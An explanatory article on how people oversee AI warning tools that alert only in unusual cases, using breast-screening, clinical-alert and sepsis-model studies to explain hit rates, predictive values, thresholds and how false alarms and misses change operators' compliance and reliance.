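# Human Oversight of AI Tools That Warn Only in Unusual Situations

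## What these tools are and what they ask of people

A warning tool is an advisory system that monitors a process or a person's work, warns only when it detects something unusual, and leaves the decision to a person. Smoke detectors and cockpit alarms are old examples. Newer ones use machine learning to look for overlooked tumours in X-ray images, patients who are developing sepsis, or prescriptions that do not fit the patient. The operator, the person who receives the warnings, must decide how to respond to each one and how far to trust the tool during the much longer periods when it gives none.

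In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. They read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) covers 12 screening sites where radiologists could do this reading in software with a feature called the safety net. (Vara, which makes the software, is among the authors' affiliations.) When a radiologist marks the four images in an examination unsuspicious, the next examination usually comes up. But if the software's suspicion score for those images is high enough, an alert appears with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist has to look again and either change the verdict or reject the suggestion.

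Radiologists saw such an alert in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations, about one in 117. At the study's average reading times, a radiologist would read for more than an hour and a half between alerts. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had breast cancer. The study counts all 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, which may be a slight overcount, since a second radiologist read the same examinations.

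### Where the boundaries lie

The same German software also puts a "normal" tag on examinations that its model classifies as highly unsuspicious. In the AI-supported group, 59% of examinations carried this tag. The tag is not a warning tool, because it gives advice on most cases and appears before the radiologist starts reading. The safety net shows its alert only after the radiologist has committed to a view. Findings about how people respond to the tag may therefore not apply to the alert, even though both are part of the same product.

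Advice on request also falls outside the definition, because the operator has to think of asking for it. AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' records for errors at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, began this way. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians using the first version pressed a button to get feedback from a large language model, and that the program reached only about 60% of visits. Clinicians have little reason to press the button when they don't suspect a mistake, which is when they most need a second look. Penda rebuilt the program to run in the background and interrupt only for serious problems. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to take an unnecessary antibiotic off a prescription. The first check still came back red in 45% of visits early in the study and in 35% by its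 end. That puts AI Consult near the edge of the category, since interruptions in a third of all consultations are hardly rare.

Systems that act by themselves also fall outside this category. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had looked at the examinations the software tagged "normal". The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%, and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group without AI. But the software would have made the decision for more than half of the women, with no operator to overrule it. By contrast, a cockpit collision-avoidance system is still a warning tool as long as the pilot flies the manoeuvre, however strictly the rules require the pilot to follow it.

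### Three meanings of "unusual"

Designers use the word "unusual" for at least three different situations, and a sensible operator would respond differently to each.

Sometimes the input is unlike the data the tool learned from. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, a paper about a program that reads chest X-rays, gives the example of a limb X-ray uploaded by mistake. The designers added a layer that flags such images. A flag indicates that the program's diagnosis is unreliable for that image, not whether the patient is ill. The operator should therefore set the diagnosis aside, find out what is odd about the input and judge the case unaided.

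Flags for unfamiliar input are also less dependable than they sound. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual methods measure either how uncertain a classifier is among the labels it knows or how far the input's internal features lie from those of the training data, and that neither is the same as whether the input is unfamiliar. A classifier trained only to sort cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane shares the features that separate the two. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard distance measure could identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The chest X-ray program combines four scores, all from the families of methods that Li and colleagues criticise. *Enhancing Clinical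 Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* describes the same problem in medicine, where a tumour of a type absent from the training data still receives a high-confidence label. The absence of a flag therefore gives the operator only weak grounds for thinking that the input resembles the training data.

In other tools, a warning means that harm is likely, or more likely than usual. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examines programs that estimate hospital patients' risk of acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis, and that raise an alert when the estimate passes a preset level. An alert may occur even when nothing in the patient's record is unusual, because it depends only on the estimated risk. Clinicians should respond by examining the patient, and perhaps by testing, treating or monitoring them more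 closely.

A warning can also mean that the tool's output contradicts what the operator has just decided, as with the antibiotic in Nairobi. Some tools detect these contradictions using statistics on past practice. MedAware, a commercial system described in *Better medicine through machine learning*, estimates how probable a given drug and dose are for a particular patient and flags very improbable orders. But rare orders are often right. In one review of patients' charts, three-quarters of MedAware's alerts were valid and three-quarters of those were clinically useful, so a little over half of all alerts were useful. In *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU* (2022), physicians reviewed 400 alerts about drug or laboratory orders that intensive care doctors had left out, and judged 52% of the alerts to be true. When a tool contradicts a decision, it helps the operator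 to ask whether there was a good reason for the decision that the tool's data do not contain.

The German safety net fits two of these descriptions, since its alert both predicts harm and signals disagreement. The alert means that the model predicts cancer, and it appears only after the radiologist has decided that there is none. The radiologist then has to examine the marked region and reconsider a judgement made seconds earlier. The model's score passed the alert level in 3,959 examinations, but no alert appeared in 1,726 of these because the radiologist had not judged the images unsuspicious, so there was no disagreement to signal.

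### Four outcomes and one threshold

Whatever "unusual" means for a given tool, each case it examines ends in one of four ways.

| | Danger present | No danger present |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool gives a warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Tool stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Two rates summarise the tool's performance. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give the standard definitions:

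hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

false alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences)

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off a warning. Readers often confuse it with the share of warnings that are false, which is usually much larger and also depends on how common the danger is.

Most modern tools compute a score for each case and give a warning when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that 1,000 cases include 10 real dangers. With a strict threshold, the tool might catch 6 of the 10 and raise 10 false alarms among the 990 harmless cases, for a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of about 1%. With a lenient threshold, the same tool might catch 9 and raise 99 false alarms, for rates of 90% and 10%. The tool's ability to tell dangerous from harmless cases is the same at both settings. In signal detection theory, the mathematical account of such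 decisions, this ability is called sensitivity (written d′) and the position of the threshold is called the criterion (c). Moving the criterion reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other, and only higher sensitivity can reduce both together.

Choosing the threshold therefore means deciding which error is worse. Vara trained separate models for its two features, one tuned to let few cancers through as "normal" and one tuned to raise few false alerts, and set the safety net's threshold so that about 1.5% of examinations would exceed it. In the hospital programs for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis, the thresholds at one site were 19.97, 2.40 and 2.67 respectively. These are evidently percentages, so a sepsis alert could appear when the estimated risk was below 3%. Penda had no numerical threshold. Its staff changed what triggered an alert by rewriting the instructions to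 the language model, with examples of what deserved a red alert. Missing vital signs did, but gaps in the patient's history mostly did not, because early versions had flagged so many of them.

The effects of a fixed threshold can also change over time. At one of the two hospitals in *Longitudinal Model Shifts*, the alert rate rose gradually over the years for all three conditions, although the conditions had not become more common and the models ranked patients about as well as before. False alarms increased, and misses did not fall. The likely cause was that staff were recording more observations per patient.

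The table also works only if someone eventually learns the truth about each case. In the German study, radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and nobody yet knows how many were false alarms and how many were cancers that the radiologist missed twice. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three more years of follow-up to find out.

### The operator's two tasks

When a warning appears, the operator can comply with it, ignore it, or cross-check it against other evidence before responding. Cross-checking takes time from other work, and sometimes there is nothing to check against; Manzey and colleagues give the example of an icing alert in flight. While the tool is silent, the operator has to decide how much independent checking to keep up. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer named the response to a warning "compliance" and the response to silence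 "reliance". Because "reliance" covers both in ordinary speech, "reliance on silence" is a clearer term for the second.

A tool's silence can be hard to interpret. An early design of AI Consult showed nothing when it found no problem, and clinicians sat waiting because they could not tell whether it had finished checking. Penda added a green tick to show that the check was complete and had raised no concerns, but clinicians still could not tell from the tick whether the tool had missed something.

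One response to that doubt is to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 test answers. Many went through the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. That AI was not a warning tool, since it graded every answer, but an operator who repeats all of a warning tool's work also gains a second opinion without saving any effort. Checking nothing saves effort but provides no second opinion. The amount of checking that the tool's record justifies is somewhere between the two, and operators mostly have to judge it by intuition.

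### Oversight in both directions

People who use a warning tool are also supposed to check it, which is easy to forget because the tool exists to check them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, by monitoring the system and intervening where necessary. They separate a task layer, where people and software do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work. These layers describe roles, and one person may fill both. For example, a radiologist who reads mammograms with the safety net switched on uses the software and oversees it at the same time.

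In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection to describe the overseer as a detector of the system's errors. The four outcomes therefore apply to the human too. A radiologist who rejects a false alert has scored a hit by detecting the software's error, and one who accepts it has missed the error. The software can also be wrong when it gives no warning, and radiologists in the German study found 20 cancers in examinations that it had tagged as normal.

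The two directions of checking are not independent, though. The safety net alerts a radiologist only after an "unsuspicious" verdict, so every correct alert goes to someone who has just got that case wrong and is poorly placed to judge the alert. In Germany's programme, a second reader and the conference that decides on suspicious cases partly remedy this. Gaube and colleagues argue more broadly that real-time oversight needs further layers, in which people examine the system's behaviour over many cases. A clinician at the bedside could hardly have noticed that kidney-injury alerts were becoming more frequent each year, but someone with the hospital's records could have.

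Oversight can fail in two opposite ways, the first being that operators ignore good warnings. During the first month of Penda's rollout, clinicians who saw red alerts corrected only slightly more of the flagged problems than colleagues whose program recorded warnings without displaying them. Penda's reviewers later found the alerts generally sound. Some clinicians may not have read them, and others had already sent the patient to the pharmacy before the warning came.

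Operators may also check less carefully because the tool has given no warning. This failure leaves fewer records, since nobody logs a check that an operator skipped. The German data contain at most a hint of it. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But images without suspicious features are quicker to read anyway, and the study could not time radiologists who worked without the software, so the figures don't show whether radiologists were sensibly saving effort or paying too little attention.

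## What a warning is worth when danger is rare

Whether an operator is right to ignore a warning depends first of all on how likely the warning is to be true. The hit rate does not settle this, because it starts from the real dangers, whereas the operator starts from a warning and wants to know whether there is a danger. Two other quantities answer the operator's question. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that the danger is real, given a warning. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that there is no danger, given silence. In terms of the four outcomes:

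PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct silences / (correct silences + misses)

Both depend on the tool and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the danger is really present. Call the base rate b, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. Dangerous cases make up a share b of the total and the tool catches H of them, so hits make up b × H of all cases. Harmless cases make up the remaining 1 − b, so false alarms make up (1 − b) × F. Putting these shares into the first formula, and doing the same for silence in the second, gives:

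PPV = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

NPV = (1 − b)(1 − F) / ((1 − b)(1 − F) + b(1 − H))

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) point out in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that this is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability based on evidence.

The result is easier to see in whole cases. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 cases, of which 10 are dangerous, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On average, the cases fall out like this:

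| | Danger present | No danger present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 9.5 | 499.5 | 509 |
| **Silence** | 0.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,491 |

Only 9 or 10 of the 509 warnings are true, so the PPV is about 1.9%. The tool is still informative, because a warning raises the probability of danger almost nineteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.9%. The probability remains low after a warning because danger is so rare to begin with.

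Silence lowers the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000, so it is right more than 99.99% of the time. But an operator with no tool who assumed that every case was harmless would be right 99.9% of the time. A high NPV is therefore weak evidence of a good tool when danger is rare. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, compared a hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with simulated alerts that fired at random. The real alert had an NPV of 97.7%, and the random one had an NPV of 98%.

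### What the base rate and the threshold change

The same tool can have almost any PPV, depending on where people use it. Keeping the hit rate at 95% and the false alarm rate at 5%, and changing only the number of real dangers, gives these values:

| Real dangers in 10,000 cases | Warnings | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 509 | 1.9% | 99.995% |
| 100 | 590 | 16% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 68% | 99.4% |
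| 5,000 | 5,000 | 95% | 95% |

In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) gave every participant an alarm with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, and varied the base rate of critical events from 5% to 80%. This change alone raised the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) from 0.10 to 0.90. They cite Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) for the point that even a highly sensitive alarm can have a low PPV when the critical event is rare. A PPV measured in one hospital, or on a test set with a high share of dangerous cases, therefore doesn't apply where the danger is rarer.

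Designers can't do much about the base rate, but they can change the warning threshold. Suppose again that 10 in 10,000 cases are dangerous, and that the tool's scores for harmless and dangerous cases form two bell curves of equal width. A stricter threshold that cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the warnings from 509 to about 58 and raise the PPV to 13%, but the tool would catch only between 7 and 8 of the 10 dangers. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the warnings to 16 and raise the PPV to 37%, but the tool would miss more than 4 of the 10 dangers.

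So a higher PPV doesn't by itself make a tool better, since a designer can raise it by accepting more misses. When danger is rare, a better hit rate barely raises the PPV. If the tool in the example caught all 10 dangers, its PPV would rise from 1.87% to 1.96%. Halving the false alarm rate would nearly double the PPV, because almost all of the warnings are false alarms.

### When to act on an unchecked warning

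An operator needs more than the PPV of 1.9% to decide how to respond to a warning. Manzey and colleagues, following Sorkin and Woods (1985) and Meyer among others, treat the response as a decision under uncertainty. If the operator cannot check the warning, they can choose between acting and not acting by comparing the expected loss from each.

Let C be the cost of acting on a false warning, and L the loss that the operator avoids by acting on a true one. Acting gains L with probability PPV and costs C with probability 1 − PPV. It is worthwhile if PPV × L is greater than (1 − PPV) × C, which rearranges to:

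act if PPV > C / (C + L)

If the loss is 99 times C, the cost of a false response, a warning is worth obeying when it has more than a 1% chance of being right. About 2% of the warnings in the example are right, so the operator should obey them even though 98% are wrong. Over all 509 warnings, obeying costs 499.5 × C in needless responses and saves 9.5 × 99C, or about 940 × C, for a net saving of roughly 441 × C.

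The bar was much higher in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment. Participants earned two points for repairing a faulty container or leaving a sound one alone, and lost two points for either mistake. Either mistake therefore left them four points worse off than the right response. That makes C equal to L and puts the bar at 50%, or a little higher because repairs took time from another task that also earned points. A participant whose alarm had a PPV of 0.30 would have scored best by ignoring it every time.

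The same comparison shows when a warning tool can be useful. In the main example, the probability of danger is about 0.005% when the tool is silent and 1.9% when it warns. The operator should do nothing even after a warning if the bar is above 1.9%, and should take precautions even without one if the bar is below 0.005%. The tool can change a sensible operator's action only when the bar falls between these two values, which here means that the loss is between about 53 and 19,000 times the cost of a false response. This range is wide, so a tool with a very low PPV can still be well worth having.

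The rule rests on several assumptions, and some of them often fail.

This calculation assumes that responding to a true warning prevents the harm. If the response worked only half the time, the average loss avoided would fall from 99C to 49.5C, and the bar for acting would rise to 1.98%. That is just above the PPV of 1.87%, so the operator should then ignore the warning. The calculation also assumes that nobody would have noticed the danger without the warning. L is the loss avoided compared with what would have happened otherwise, so it is zero for a true warning about something the operator is already dealing with.

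The PPV is an average over every case above the threshold, and a case that barely passes is less likely to be dangerous than one with an extreme score. An operator who can see the score should therefore use the probability for that score instead of the PPV. The same reasoning can be used to set the threshold, so that the tool warns whenever a case's estimated risk exceeds C/(C + L). One of the hospitals described earlier raised sepsis alerts at an estimated risk of about 2.7%. If its estimates were accurate, that threshold would suit a hospital where missing a chance to treat sepsis was about 36 times as bad as responding needlessly.

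Operators also have to know the PPV, which is slow to learn from experience when only one warning in 54 is true. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants had 100 practice trials with feedback and still overestimated the lowest PPV and underestimated the two highest.

Finally, the rule treats each warning as a separate decision with fixed stakes. It counts the five-hundredth false alarm as no more harmful than the first, although people may have begun to respond more slowly by then. It also leaves out the option of a quick check, which is often better than either obeying or ignoring the warning.

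### Why a second opinion needs different errors

A warning tool's contribution depends on whether anyone would have noticed the danger without it. Suppose that 100 dangers occur and that an operator working alone finds 80. A tool with a hit rate of 80% also finds 80. If the tool's errors are independent of the operator's, it will catch about 16 of the 20 dangers that the operator missed, leaving about 4 that both miss. But the same cases may be difficult for both. If the tool misses exactly the same 20, it contributes nothing, although its hit rate is still 80%.

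A tool that finds far fewer dangers could do better. Suppose it finds only 50 of the 100 dangers, but those 50 include 15 of the 20 that the operator misses. With its help, the operator would miss only 5. The tool's value depends on its hit rate among the cases that the operator gets wrong, and its overall hit rate can be a poor guide to that. The 204 cancers credited to the German safety net are informative because each came from an examination that a radiologist had just called unsuspicious.

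Shared errors also do harm when a warning is false. If the radiologist and the software both mistake a harmless shadow on an X-ray for a problem, the software's warning will look like confirmation, and the radiologist may drop a justified doubt.

When a person and a tool make different errors, they could do better together than either alone, but people don't always combine the two well. Wiczorek and colleagues asked 60 students to say whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3. In some blocks, a red or green cue before each image indicated whether the 3 was there. In the groups with the most accurate cues, following the cue every time would have given a sensitivity (d′) of 3.03. These participants scored about 1 without cues and 2.39 in their last block with them. The cues helped, but participants gave them too little weight and did worse than the cues would have done alone. The cues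 appeared on every trial and the digit was present half the time, so the result may not hold for rare warnings. It does show that adding up two hit rates overstates what a person and a tool will achieve together.

### Tools that learn when to advise

If the operator's mistakes are what matter, a tool could try to predict them as well as the danger. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this idea in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Participants first estimated, without help, how likely a criminal defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. A program then used the case details, the person's estimate and an algorithm's estimate to decide whether to show the person the algorithm's estimate.

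The researchers trained the program on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment, marking the ones where the algorithm had been more accurate. They then recruited 1,096 people online to judge 50 defendants each under one of five arrangements. The score in the table is one minus the squared gap between the estimate and what happened, averaged over cases, so higher is better. In the last two columns, an estimate above 30% counts as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms.

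| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | False alarms among harmless cases | Misses among real violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The program showed its advice in only 37% of cases, yet it led to better estimates than constant advice did, by a small but statistically significant margin. The random condition is the important control because it shows that giving advice less often helps only if the tool picks the right moments. The condition in the last row relied on knowledge of the outcomes that no real tool would have, so it shows how much room there is for a better program.

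Selective advice also seems to have preserved the differences between people's judgments and the algorithm's that make a second opinion valuable. People who worked without advice gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never gave a zero. People with selective advice gave zeros 11% of the time, but people who always saw the algorithm's estimates almost never did, apparently because they had learned to imitate it even where people had done better.

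The last column shows a problem for warning tools, though, because selective advice produced more misses than any other arrangement. This happened because the researchers had trained the program to reduce the size of errors without treating misses as worse than false alarms. About a third of the defendants broke the terms. At that base rate, selective advice beats constant advice only if a miss is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. In the earlier example, a miss was 99 times as bad. The participants were also members of the public rather than judges, and the program gave advice in 37% of cases, which is too often to count as a rare warning.

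*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) adds two considerations that Noti and Chen left out. Advice that contradicts someone takes time and effort to think through (a "reconciliation cost"), and the person may reject it anyway. The method first estimates how likely a particular person is to accept such advice, mainly from how confident that person is. It then searches for a set of if-then rules that keeps the sum of two penalties low. One penalty is for wrong decisions, weighted by the probability that the person would accept the advice, and the other is a fixed amount, α, for every contradiction. Raising α makes the tool contradict people less often. In use, the tool gives advice only if one of its rules covers the case and the person is at least 50% likely to accept.

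In the notation of the previous rule, if a is the probability that the operator accepts the warning and k is the cost of the interruption, a warning is worth giving when:

a × (PPV × L − (1 − PPV) × C) > k

With a PPV of 1.9% and L = 99C, an accepted warning is worth about 0.87C on average. If operators accept half of all warnings, true and false alike, a warning is worth about 0.43C on average, and the tool should not warn if the interruption causes a greater loss than that.

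Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method with simulated people on three real and two synthetic data sets. It generally did better than comparable methods that ignored how people respond to advice. But like Noti and Chen's program, it counts every error equally, which would be dangerous in a warning tool. In the example with 10 dangers in 10,000 cases, a tool that never warned would produce at most 10 errors, while an operator who obeyed every warning would make about 500, so training would favour the tool that never warned. Designers could fix this by weighting misses more heavily than false alarms.

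The second feature is harder to fix. Confident people are less likely to accept advice, so the method tends to withhold it from people who are confident and wrong, who may need it most. A designer might reasonably give them a more forceful warning instead of none.

When danger is rare, a program also has few examples to learn from. The algorithm had been closer to the truth in a third of Noti and Chen's training cases, which gave their program about 2,000 examples of useful advice. If 10 in 10,000 cases are dangerous and the operator misses 2 of them, it would take ten million cases to collect 2,000 missed dangers. The German safety net needs no such training because it just responds to disagreement.

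### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned many of these lessons from one product, the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American health-records company Epic Systems. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

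Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The model's score reached the alert threshold in 6,971 stays (18%) but stayed below it in 1,709 of the sepsis cases. These counts give a hit rate of 33%, a false alarm rate of 17%, a PPV of 12% and an NPV of about 95%. Since 93% of all stays involved no sepsis, staff learned very little from the absence of an alert.

By the rule above, a PPV of 12% is acceptable if the response to an alert is to examine the patient and catching a case of sepsis is worth more than about seven needless examinations. The low hit rate is a more serious problem, as is the fact that only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received timely antibiotics. Unless the alerts themselves had prompted the treatment of the others, the model identified a patient whom clinicians were failing to treat promptly in only about one in 38 hospital stays with an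 alert.

Epic had reported much better results, with an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with the 0.63 that the Michigan researchers found. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how sepsis and its onset were defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model had learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised it.

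A later Michigan study examined this overlap in the records of 77,000 patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model looked accurate when the evaluation included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, reports that accuracy fell to 62% with only the data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only the data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs encoded what clinicians already suspected. The model's first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A tool that detects danger because a doctor is already treating it can have a decent hit rate and still be nearly useless as a second opinion.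 Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in different clinical routines and published evidence of benefits to patients.

Timing also affects what counts as a true alert. Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, 7,183 of which produced an alert. The PPV was 31% if an alert counted as true when the patient had sepsis at any point in the stay, but 7.6% if sepsis had to occur within six hours after the alert. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

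The number of alerts could also change quickly without anyone changing the threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the patients who remained were sicker. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

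Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions in four health systems and found an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. At thresholds set for a 60% hit rate, the PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The new version also held up much better when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it appears to offer more of an independent second opinion.

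The four systems show how the base rate affects PPV. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the lowest false alarm rate of the four, at 4%, while Oregon Health & Science University's was 12%. Oregon still had the higher PPV, 26% against 20%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients studied there.

All of these PPVs count patients, but staff may see several alerts for the same patient. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version at three hospitals near Boston while it ran without showing its alerts to staff. The PPV was 14.5% counting patients and about 4% counting individual predictions, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first made the model's ranking of patients barely better than chance.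 The researchers think that early false alerts suppressed later alerts that would have come at the right time.

Their results by age show that a higher PPV does not imply a higher base rate. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of hospital stays among patients under 34 and 7% among those over 69, yet the PPV was higher in the younger group, at 23% against 14%. Both groups had the same threshold, but few younger patients reached it, so the false alarm rate was under 1% for them and 32% for the older patients. The hit rate was also lower in the younger group, at 35% against 67%. To catch more sepsis in younger patients, a hospital would need a lower threshold for them and would have to accept a lower PPV.

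## Acting on a warning and trusting silence

Meyer developed the distinction between compliance with warnings and reliance on silence in papers from 2001 and 2004. He argued that a rational operator would base compliance only on PPV and reliance only on NPV. If people behave this way, extra false alarms will make them slower to act on warnings without changing how much they rely on silence, and extra misses will make them rely less on silence without slowing their response to warnings. Experiments support only part of this prediction.

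### The argument step by step

Meyer's example is a cockpit system that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can make an aircraft's engine fail. Suppose that the pilot can turn on a heater as a precaution, at a small cost in engine power. The argument then has four premises:

1. When deciding about the heater, the pilot knows whether the system is giving a warning or is silent.
2. The best decision depends only on how likely ice is at that moment and on what each possible mistake would cost.
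3. During a warning, the probability of ice is the PPV. During silence, it is 1 − NPV.
4. The costs of the mistakes do not depend on how often the system is wrong.

By the earlier rule, the pilot should turn on the heater whenever the probability of ice is greater than C/(C + L), where C is the loss from a needless precaution and L is the loss that a necessary one avoids. This probability is the PPV during a warning and 1 − NPV during silence, so each decision depends on only one of the two values. A pilot whose system never misses ice should therefore ignore the carburettor until the next warning, even if most warnings are false.

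The argument is about changing either the PPV or the NPV while the other stays fixed, which designers can rarely do. Lowering a tool's warning threshold normally reduces the PPV and raises the NPV. A rational operator should respond by complying with warnings less and relying on silence more.

### Drones, gauges and blurred digits

Dixon and Wickens (2006), at the University of Illinois, tested these predictions with simulated drones in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. Pilots steered a drone between waypoints, searched for targets on the ground and watched four gauges for system failures, with an alarm to help with the gauges. A pilot who trusts the alarm's silence can look away from the gauges and search for targets, so performance on the other tasks is a measure of reliance on silence. The speed of response to an alarm is a measure of compliance. More misses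 affected only reliance on silence, as Meyer's argument predicts. More false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, but the evidence for an effect on both was statistically weak.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of this experiment with 39 student pilots and tracked their eye movements. Each pilot faced ten system failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The last two columns of the table cover failures that occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target.

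| Alarm | Share of looking time spent on gauges in quiet periods | Delay before first look at gauges | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s (from the failure) | 92% |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 s | 100% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 s | 42% |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 4.0 s | 58% |

Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures behaved as a rational operator would. They watched the gauges more, and when the alarm sounded, they looked as quickly as pilots with a perfect alarm. Pilots whose alarm was prone mostly to false alarms took about four times as long to look, then examined the gauges for roughly another seven seconds before responding. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond to warnings more slowly or less often after many false ones. Busy pilots with either faulty alarm detected far fewer failures than pilots with no alarm.

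The 11.3% figure is surprising because pilots in that group looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with a perfect alarm, even though their alarm caught nine failures in ten. The one missed failure may explain part of this difference, and the percentages are based on few events, since each pilot faced ten failures.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) designed a cleaner test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* and published it as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In 40 of 80 half-minute trials, the gauge moved out of its safe range (a failure) and the student had to press a key. One group had no aid and one had a perfect alarm. Another group's alarm caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms, so its PPV was 56% and its NPV was 100%.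 The last group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures, so its PPV was 100% and its NPV was 56%. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

Misses did not affect compliance. After a true alarm, students with the miss-prone alarm responded in 0.37 seconds on average, and those with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds students without any aid needed to notice a failure themselves.

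To measure reliance on silence, the researchers looked at how well students followed the target early in each trial, before any alarm or failure. The average error was 182 with the miss-prone alarm and 243 with the false-alarm-prone one, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The gap between 182 and 243 could be due to chance, but the students who got false alarms did clearly worse than those with a perfect alarm. They were apparently watching the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though its silence was never wrong. Both kinds of error made students rely less on silence, but only false alarms also made them respond less well to warnings.

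In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), Rice had participants search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that recommended an answer. The aid was right between 55% and 100% of the time and was prone either to false alarms or to misses. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance on silence, while misses greatly reduced reliance on silence and slightly reduced compliance.

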